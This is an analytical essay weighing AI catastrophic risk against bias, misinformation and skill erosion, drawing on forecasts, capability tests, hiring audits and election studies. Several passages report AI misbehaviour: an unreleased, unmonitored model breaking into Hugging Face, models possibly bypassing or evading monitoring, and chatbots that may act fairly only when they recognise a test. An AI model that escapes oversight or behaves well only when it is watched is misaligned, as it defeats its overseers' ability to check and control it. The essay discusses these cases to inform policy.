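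OpenAI doesn't say which test persuasion failed. Its explanation refers to the definition of severe harm, which suggests that it didn't expect thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions in losses. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, concluded that the only technical ground for excluding persuasion was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He accepts that a company has less need to prepare for a harm that people can deal with after it starts, but objects that persuasion may leave those people unable to deal with it. Suppose an AI convinces most of a country, including its judges, that a rigged election was fair. In principle, a court could reverse the harm by ordering a new vote, but the judges and most voters would see no reason to hold one.

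How much this matters depends on how persuasive AI becomes. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) mention research at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. The chatbots could change minds, in this case for the better, but they were far from able to convince almost anyone of anything. Goldman and Kahn also quote an anonymous safety researcher who thought usage rules were a reasonable way to handle persuasion, because it is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than helping with a weapon.

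Persuasion is hard to test, which explains why OpenAI would stop treating it as a tracked category. But OpenAI created its research categories for dangers it can't yet measure well, so this difficulty doesn't explain why persuasion isn't one of them. Mowshowitz has a strong argument here. If extreme persuasion would be hard for the people affected to notice, a company has good reason to keep measuring models' persuasive abilities while they are still weak.

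The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act, names four systemic risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some members of the European Parliament objected when an earlier draft made testing for disinformation voluntary.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the code and a California law, covers all four. It defines harmful manipulation to include influence operations and election interference. But OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory", sets no capability levels for it, and prefers to watch for misuse after release. OpenAI must therefore address disinformation again, but its commitments are much weaker than those it makes for bioweapons.

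The severity threshold is also lower in this document, which includes any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI's framework starts at thousands of deaths. Neither bias nor skill erosion appears among the four systemic risks. The EU regulates bias mainly through separate rules for high-risk uses of AI such as hiring, so its absence from this list doesn't mean European lawmakers consider it unimportant.

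### How likely a catastrophe is

The premise about probability is the hardest to support. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting past fires, but anyone counting past human extinctions will find none, whether the risk has been high or low. Bostrom argues that humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years is good evidence that natural dangers such as asteroids are unlikely to kill everyone in any one century. That survival is not evidence about AI, which is one of the "threats we have no track record of surviving."

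He also warns against trusting very low estimates. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is badly wrong, and a 1% chance of disaster if it is, the overall risk is at least 1 in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the original estimate. This is a good reason not to round small risks down to zero, but we can't use it to determine whether the risk from AI is 0.1% or 10%.

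The largest attempt to quantify the risk is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 169 participants, of whom 89 were experts and 80 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others of their own type, and later in mixed groups. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that participants could win prizes for accuracy on questions with answers due in 2024 and 2030. Because no one would survive to collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, the organizers also rewarded persuasive arguments and accurate predictions of what other participants would say.

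Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, counting all causes. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave about a 3% chance of extinction caused by AI, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. Months of argument changed few minds, although participants had a financial incentive to persuade others.

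The eightfold gap between a 0.38% and a 3% chance of extinction may not change the ranking of the four harms. With 8 billion people, the lower estimate means about 30 million expected deaths and the higher one 240 million, and both are far more than the deaths anyone attributes to biased or misleading AI. The gap matters more for deciding how much to spend on safety, or how much economic benefit to give up for it.

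There are reasons to doubt both groups. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long prioritized extinction risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been the more worried ones. People who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to do so for pandemics and nuclear war, so part of the disagreement may come from a general sense of how dangerous the world is. Question wording can matter even more. In a related survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in...") instead of percentages. Wording probably affects experts with settled views less, but nobody tested that in the tournament.

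One way to choose between the groups is to compare their forecasting records so far. Of the tournament's 172 questions, Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* checked 38 that now have answers. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when one did. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, compared with 24.6% for experts. But both groups overestimated progress in green technology, and their accuracy across all the questions was almost identical. Individual forecasters didn't beat a simple rule that nothing would change.

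Accuracy also had no clear relationship with beliefs about extinction, so the resolved questions don't show whether 1% or 6% is nearer the truth. They do weaken one reason for low estimates, the belief that AI would improve slowly, which has been wrong so far. None of them tested whether powerful AI can be controlled, so people who expect that it can be haven't been proved wrong.

More recent estimates are higher but no easier to check. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged the risk from current models to be low, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, far more than even the tournament's experts expected. Hubinger sees evidence that outsiders don't, but people who are alarmed by AI are also more likely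 to choose his job. The Delphi panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities was higher still, but it also included purely financial disasters.

Small annual risks also add up. A steady 0.1% a year becomes roughly 7% by the end of the century, close to the experts' figure for extinction. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017) pointed out that countries tend to spend too little on preventing such disasters, because each pays the full cost of its own efforts while the whole world shares the benefit. If that is still true for AI, the risk is probably neglected relative to its size.

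### What tests of AI models show

Tests of what AI can do provide more direct evidence than forecasts, but they cover only some of the steps that lead to a catastrophe. The results so far support different conclusions for biology and cybersecurity.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This makes it less likely that models of that generation would let an untrained person make a pathogen, which is close to what OpenAI means by "High" biological capability. A laboratory trial can catch failures that written tests easily miss, such as contaminating a sample despite having perfect instructions. But a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, and its results are weak evidence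 of how much AI would help a trained biologist.

The models have also changed since mid-2025. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an independent assessment of a model that OpenAI released in November. The model was highly capable on the biology benchmarks, but its results relative to its predecessors were mixed and showed no clear jump in ability. More worryingly, an early variant with one layer of protection switched off rarely refused to help with tasks about evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every time, and the versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. Benchmarks can't show whether a novice could now succeed in a laboratory. Repeating the 153-person trial with current models would be much more informative.

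The cybersecurity results raise the probability more clearly. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out "Critical" abilities in its upcoming Astra model. Earlier models had reached only "High". By September 1, when it published *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold. This means that with suitable tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

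The UK AI Security Institute has since tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest simulated company network. In December 2026 it reported that both models broke in without help in every completed run. The safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so a real attack on a well-defended company would be harder.

These results show an ability to cause severe damage, but killing a million people would take much more than breaking into a company. An attacker would also have to reach systems that keep people alive and keep those systems offline long enough for backups to fail. Hacking skills could also contribute to a catastrophe without a human attacker. OpenAI warns in its framework that a model able to act independently for long periods and bypass its monitoring might make it impossible for the company to track any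 other risk. Good hacking skills therefore make a loss of control more feasible, but they are little evidence of whether a model would try to escape control.

### Whether people would get a second chance

The most important disagreement about the argument may be over whether AI failures will arrive gradually enough to learn from. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. They found that optimists and pessimists about that risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, and much less in their values. However, podcast guests aren't a representative sample, and they were debating how dangerous AI is, not whether catastrophic risk should come before bias, where values could easily matter more.

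Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, thinks catastrophic risk from AI is overstated, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can control superintelligent AI permanently. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects developers to improve AI step by step and find countermeasures as problems appear, much as email providers learned to filter spam. He also thinks advances will spread too quickly for any one group to gain a lasting advantage. Yampolskiy replies that keeping a superintelligent system safe forever would be like writing the most complex software ever made without ever having a bug in it, and that people wouldn't recover from its failure as they do from ordinary software failures.

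A security breach in 2026 offers some support to both LeCun and Yampolskiy. During testing, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. After the breach, OpenAI paused training for about two weeks and made continuous monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% more computing. LeCun could point out that the company learned from a limited failure and improved its safeguards. Yampolskiy could answer that the safeguards came after the failure, and that this works only if people survive the first failure.

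The breach does make the premise about preparing beforehand more convincing, because the safeguard existed in principle but was missing when OpenAI needed it. It also shows that there are practical safeguards to fund. It is much harder to say how much safety the extra 20% buys. Monitoring that catches an ordinary break-in could fail against a model that can evade it, so even someone who accepts all four premises needs separate evidence that the available safeguards would prevent the catastrophe they fear.

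## The case for putting misinformation and bias first

People who put misinformation and bias first argue that efforts to reduce these harms can be checked. An auditor can measure how a hiring program treats women, wait for the company to change it, and measure again, but nobody can check whether a safeguard prevented a catastrophe that might never have happened. Supporters of this ranking also argue that these harms already have victims, mostly people with little power to resist, and that courts and regulators can act under existing laws.

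Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, made this case in March 2023 with Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They were responding to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They argued that the letter focused on imaginary future minds and left out exploited workers, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They blamed these harms on the people and companies that build and use AI, and wanted regulators to make companies disclose what they build and answer for the results.

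There is good evidence that public audits make companies fix their products, or at least the faults the audits measure. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested three companies' software for classifying faces as male or female. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Two companies that the first audit hadn't covered still misclassified 22% and 31% of these women.

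The argument about power is partly moral, since many people think a harm matters more when it falls on someone who is already badly off. It is also about neglect, because the people who set priorities have a personal reason to prevent an engineered pandemic, which could kill them too, but few of them will ever have a program reject their application for a warehouse job. This doesn't prove that bias is the more neglected harm, because countries also underspend on preventing global disasters.

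Having victims today does not by itself make a harm urgent. If bias does about the same damage every year, delaying work on it by a year adds one year's damage. But that loss is nearly certain, whereas delaying work to prevent a catastrophe does harm only if the catastrophe comes and earlier work would have stopped it.

Even so, rejected job applications are not comparable to 80 million expected deaths. Anyone who puts bias first overall has to think that catastrophe is far less likely than 1%, or that efforts to prevent it achieve very little.

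### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give reasons to believe both. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but were still treated as technologies. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and adopting those products. A company can release a better model every month, but a hospital has to test it, retrain staff and work out who is liable for mistakes. They expect adoption to take decades, which would leave time to find and repair failures.

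*AI as Normal Technology* recommends addressing catastrophic risks mainly through resilience, along with research to reduce uncertainty about them. For example, a hospital that can run on paper records for a week is safer from a cyberattack, whether a person or an AI carries it out. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if AI is a normal technology, discrimination and the erosion of trust matter more than the catastrophic risks, because they arise when people and organizations use AI for their own ends, which doesn't require AI to become superintelligent.

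However, slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. When OpenAI's unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, no hospital or bank had adopted it. Criminals can also start using AI without going through an institution's purchasing process. The thesis is more convincing about how quickly AI will change hospitals than about how quickly a dangerous model could do damage.

Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of regulating AI because of speculative risks. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that this argument doesn't apply to laws on harms that generative AI causes now, such as misinformation and deepfakes. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, their thesis is mostly a reason to rank catastrophic risk lower. How high to rank bias and misinformation depends on how much damage they do.

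### How language models treat job applicants

Economists test employers for discrimination by sending out pairs of applications that are identical except for the name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran this test on 14 language models. For each of about 6,000 real ads for entry-level jobs in the US, they invented four pairs of candidates, one with a distinctively Black name and the other with a distinctively white name. Each model evaluated 24,024 pairs, answering yes or no to a phone interview for each candidate.

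GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of pairs. In the other 1,396 pairs, it chose the white name 953 times and the Black name 443 times. The difference of 510 is a gap of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs. An earlier field experiment with 108 of America's largest companies found a gap of 1.6 points.

None of the 13 newer models significantly favored white names. Nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested favored women, by up to 5.8 points.

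A gap that hurts white or male applicants is still bias, and Gao and colleagues say that a gap in either direction is unfair. But these results are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI bias falls on the people with the least power. They suggest that developers reduced one bias and, in some models, created the opposite bias.

Even these gaps may depend on how researchers ask the question. For *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five current models about hiring, lending and emergency medical care. Again, only the names differed. The models rated applicants from one to five, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applicants at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 points, too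 small to distinguish from zero. Being listed first helped an applicant about as much as any name did.

The models identified undisguised audits nearly every time, so their good behavior might have depended on recognizing the test. To check this, Vohra and Ravikiran hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. When given an open question about the purpose of these requests, the models called them fairness tests only 2% of the time. The hiring results still ruled out a penalty as large as the one an earlier study had found in decisions about charitable aid. For lending and medical care, the test was too imprecise to rule out a penalty of that size.

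Names reveal little about who someone is, though. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone. It also cites a study of 14.8 million prompts in which the size and even the direction of bias changed with the cue researchers used to indicate a group. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that the wording of job ads also matters. Inclusive language led some models to favor non-white candidates, while an emphasis on "cultural fit" led some to penalize them. A model can also favor a group in one decision and disadvantage it in another. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were more likely to hire women but recommended lower pay for them.

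Passing a test with names doesn't show that an employer's model treats everyone fairly. These audits also gave general-purpose models short instructions, while many employers buy specialized screening products that outsiders can't easily test.

### What biased systems have done to people

The best evidence about a system in real use comes from health care. In a 2019 study in *Science*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a hospital's records on a commercial program that chose patients for extra care by predicting how much each would cost. Less money went to Black patients than to equally sick white patients, so the program scored Black patients as healthier than they were. The researchers calculated that removing this bias would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. Swapping patients' names would not have revealed the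 bias, because it came from using predicted cost to choose patients.

By early estimates, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud between 2005 and 2019 in the childcare benefits scandal, and the government has since recognized more than 40,000 victims. Many parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes or jobs. Child protection authorities placed more than 1,000 children from affected families in care. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

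Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the software's part in this. From 2013, a self-learning program scored benefit applications for the risk of errors and fraud, and it gave higher scores to applicants without Dutch citizenship. Officials reviewed the riskiest cases by hand, but the program didn't show why it had flagged a family.

AI bias caused only part of the scandal. The accusations began years before the program, and officials interpreted the law so harshly that a small mistake could cost a family its entire benefit. An unbiased program would still have sent some families into the same ordeal, but the biased one sent more foreign families into it. The aftermath also shows that the harm from bias isn't always easy to reverse. The government offered victims at least €30,000 each, but it was still working through claims years later, and compensation can't restore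 the years children spent away from their parents.

### One model, many employers

A human recruiter's prejudice affects one company's applicants, who can apply elsewhere. If many companies use the same model, an applicant it misjudges may be rejected by all of them. Suppose 1,000 qualified women and 1,000 qualified men each apply to ten employers, and each employer's screening rejects 12% of the women and 10% of the men.

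| | Ten employers make unrelated mistakes | Ten employers share one model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections of women | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Wrongful rejections of men | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Women rejected by all ten | 0 | 120 |
| Men rejected by all ten | 0 | 100 |

The bias causes 200 extra rejections of women in both cases. When mistakes are unrelated, those rejections are spread over many women, nearly all of whom get through at most of the other employers. With a shared model, they fall on 20 women whom every employer rejects. Auditing one employer at a time would show the same two-point gap in both cases.

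The example assumes that the model gives each person the same result every time. Real employers advertise different jobs and adjust their software, so the effect would be weaker. But Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, found that separate systems trained on the same data tend to fail the same people.

The lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* concerns hiring software that many employers use. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and every employer turned him down. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* that some rejections allegedly came within hours. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say people submitted more than 356 million applications through the platform in 2024.

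Mobley sued in February 2023 under laws that Congress passed long before employers had such software. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed claims of "disparate impact", where a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent because they had plausibly delegated some rejections to its software. In March 2026, Lin also held that the federal law against age discrimination protects job applicants as well as employees (HR Dive, 2026). In June, she let claims under California law and a disability claim go ahead.

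These rulings support the view that existing law can apply to AI. But nearly four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the company's latest arguments, filed on November 10. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of the more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. It also says applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. If that is right, the disputed features may have made little difference.

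Workday says the plaintiffs' expert couldn't analyze the age claim because the data they obtained doesn't include applicants' ages. Even when a harm is measurable in principle, the people it affects may have no way to measure it. Judge Lin will hear arguments on March 9, 2027 about whether applicants can sue as a group.

Newer laws are meant to fill such gaps, but they make bias more tractable only if someone enforces them. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims. New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since 2023, with fines of up to $1,500 a day per violation. But when the state comptroller's auditors examined 32 companies that the city had already checked, they found at least 17 possible violations where the city had found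 one.

### How often chatbots give false answers

The claim that AI spreads misinformation can mean that chatbots give false answers, that they can change people's minds, or that they have changed elections and what the public believes. Each of these needs different evidence. There is plenty of evidence that chatbots give false answers, but very little that they have changed elections.

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave the answers, in 14 languages. The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of them. The most common fault was poor sourcing, such as a missing or misleading reference. Major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information, appeared in 20% of answers, and this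 figure is the better estimate of how often the chatbots misinformed people. The journalists may have been strict judges, because broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims circulating online. In August 2025, the chatbots repeated the claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. One reason is that they answered every question in 2025, after declining to answer 31% in 2024. Some of NewsGuard's prompts imitate a propagandist who wants help, so 35% isn't the error rate an ordinary user would see. All these models now have successors, which may do better or worse.

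A chatbot's error rate should also be compared with that of the sources people would otherwise use. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran randomized trials in which 2,858 people in the UK researched political topics with either a chatbot or an internet search. Both groups ended up believing more true statements and fewer false ones, to about the same extent. Chatbots can therefore give many wrong answers without leaving users worse informed than they would otherwise have been. The danger is greater when people ask a chatbot something they would otherwise have asked a doctor or a lawyer.

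### How well chatbots persuade

Two large studies published in December 2025 tested how well AI persuades people. In one, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in the UK talk to 19 language models about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and instructing it to use a particular strategy increased it by as much as 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, made little difference. The most persuasive setup moved people's opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale.

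The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. Someone who trains a chatbot purely to persuade may therefore get one that misleads people, even without asking it to lie.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, reports experiments on chatbot persuasion before real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential vote, about 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. The shift toward Harris was about four times as large as the typical effect of political ads in earlier experiments. In similar experiments before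 the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved around 10 points toward that candidate.

A shift on such a scale may not change a vote, because someone who moves from 10 to 14 out of 100 still votes for the other candidate. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study, while a campaign would first have to get its opponents' voters to talk to its chatbot. A chatbot that people already used every day wouldn't face that obstacle if it began to favor one side. The experiments are therefore strongest as evidence for watching the companies that run popular chatbots, and they make OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion harder to defend.

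### What happened in elections

Many commentators predicted a wave of deepfakes in 2024, when about half the world's population lived in countries holding national elections. In one alarming case that January, thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a call in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged them not to vote in the state's primary. But Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation about elections, politics and social issues that its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year. The Alan Turing Institute found 27 AI-generated items that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections, and no evidence that they changed a result.

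Kapoor and Narayanan looked at 78 uses of AI in elections around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. In the deceptive cases, they judged that someone could have made similar content cheaply without AI. So although they believe present harms outweigh catastrophe, they don't rank AI election fakes highly.

In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Felix Simon and Sacha Altay explain why the effects were so small. False stories were already plentiful before generative AI, and their influence is limited by people's attention, which doesn't grow when more stories are produced. Most people see little misinformation, and those who seek it out usually hold the views it supports. A fake video also has to outweigh the parties, friends and news sources that voters have trusted for years. This explanation fits fake articles and images well, but it fits chatbots less well because the user starts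 the conversation and may spend half an hour in it.

More recent influence operations have varied widely in reach. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian campaign (*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, The Record, 2026). The Russian operators set up a fake research center in Latin America, hired local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents. Officials had to deny some of the resulting stories. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written social media comments seem to have attracted little notice.

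In both campaigns, using a trusted intermediary, such as a research center or a news outlet, worked best. AI made the documents and articles easier to produce, but the operators still needed people to get them to an audience. An official denial shows only that a story spread, not that anyone believed it. Much more capable models were available during the US midterms of November 2026, so counting the fakes that circulated and the people who saw them would test whether the 2024 findings still hold.

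Election results might also fail to show a slower harm. As people get used to fakes, politicians can dismiss genuine recordings as AI-generated. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested this tactic in experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation gained support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. Better fakes could eventually weaken trust in video too. So far, elections have provided little evidence for the expert panel's estimate of a 13% chance that false information from AI will cause a catastrophe by 2030.

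### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many people who put misinformation and bias first also claim that warnings about extinction draw attention away from these harms. In 2023, the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop "talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes this demand. If the claim is true, talking about extinction has a downside even when the danger is real.

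Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups. Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how large their impact would be.

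Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment. The headlines didn't lower ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms, and in the first experiment those ratings rose by 0.18 points.

One result suggested that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The third, larger experiment found no such drop. In all the groups, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, though they rated the impact of the two about equally.

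The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people care less about bias, but they didn't test the effect of years of such headlines. They also measured public concern, while the distraction claim is often about money, laws and researchers' time, where a dollar or an hour spent on one harm isn't available for another.

The limited evidence on funding doesn't support the claim that warnings about extinction draw money away from work on AI's present harms. In August 2023, a few months after those warnings filled the news, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. That was more than twice its 2021 grant. The foundation also gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. That November, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for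 work on AI's present harms and AI in the public interest. These grants might have been larger without the warnings, but funders didn't abandon the field.

Researchers' time is harder to trace. In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 papers and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. If few people work in both fields, growth in safety research probably doesn't come mainly from ethics researchers switching fields. But the data can't show whether students who would have studied bias chose extinction risk instead.

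The two causes may even help each other. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the least effective theme for mobilizing them, and jobs and children the most effective. The researchers want stronger safeguards against catastrophe, and they advise campaigners to build support for those safeguards by talking about everyday harms. Narayanan once believed the distraction argument but has since said publicly that he was wrong. He thinks safety groups and ethics groups have often benefited from each other's work, though they rarely cooperate.

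The best evidence for the distraction claim comes from laws and policy, but it is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud and privacy as well as dangerous capabilities. A few days later, three of the four discussions of risk at the UK's AI Safety Summit were about catastrophic dangers. In September 2025, California's governor signed a law on catastrophic risks from AI, and two weeks later he vetoed a bill to limit employers' use of automated decisions about workers. But California's rules against discriminatory hiring software took effect at about the same time.

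The clearest case of present harms losing priority is the European Union's delay of part of its AI Act. From August 2026, the Act was due to require companies to check training data for bias and let a person oversee the system when AI is put to high-risk uses such as hiring. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act's duties on systemic risks such as loss of control have applied since August 2025.

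European job applicants will therefore wait more than two years longer for these protections than the public waited for the rules on catastrophic risk. The delay was mainly due to concerns about the cost of complying, and fear of extinction doesn't seem to have caused it. The European Commission proposed the delay because technical standards weren't ready and because it wanted to reduce the burden on businesses. The same amendment also addressed a present harm by banning apps that make fake nude images of real people.

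## The case for treating skill erosion as less urgent

A job applicant can't opt out of an employer's screening software. Someone who forgets how to write a good cover letter because a chatbot writes them usually chose the chatbot and can stop using it. This difference is one reason for thinking that skill erosion can wait while people deal with the other three harms. No single author makes the full argument, but a reconstruction from the parts that different people hold has six premises:

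1. People can relearn a skill they have lost.
2. A lost skill matters only when the tool that replaced it is missing or wrong.
3. The loss is slow and visible, so there is time to respond.
4. Users and employers bear much of the cost, which gives them a reason to correct it.
5. Skill erosion doesn't typically kill people or violate their rights.
6. Attention is scarce, so work on one harm leaves less for the others.

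Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, give some support to the first premise. They expect people to lose skills that they hand over to AI entirely, but think that basic abilities such as attention and working memory may be more resilient. Research on brain training has generally found that practice improves the trained task and little else. If basic abilities change so little with practice, they may also hold up under disuse, and people would still have the abilities they need to relearn lost skills. Cash and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and they list refresher training among the open questions.

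The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah comes close to the second premise in *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?* (*The Atlantic*, October 2025), where he argues that most forms of deskilling are harmless in the long view. The third premise fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that institutions will take decades to adopt AI. For the fourth, The Next Web's *Never-skilling* cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that half of organizations worldwide would require "AI-free" skills tests through 2026.

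The expert panel ranked overreliance 20th of 24 risks by severity, which fits the fifth premise. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) support the sixth premise, though they reject the conclusion. They compare setting AI policy to triage, in which a doctor decides which patients to see first, but they think attention to deskilling is already overdue.

### What a lost skill costs

A formula makes the second premise more exact:

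**Cost of losing a skill = (chance that the tool is absent or wrong × extra harm without the skill) + value of having the skill for its own sake**

Losing a skill to a tool can do harm when the tool is absent, as in a power cut or an exam that forbids it, or when it gives a bad answer. The extra harm is how much worse things then turn out for the person than they would have with the skill, so it is zero if even an expert would have missed the tool's mistake. The person also loses whatever the skill would be worth if the tool never failed, such as the pleasure a pianist gets from playing a piece she could have streamed.

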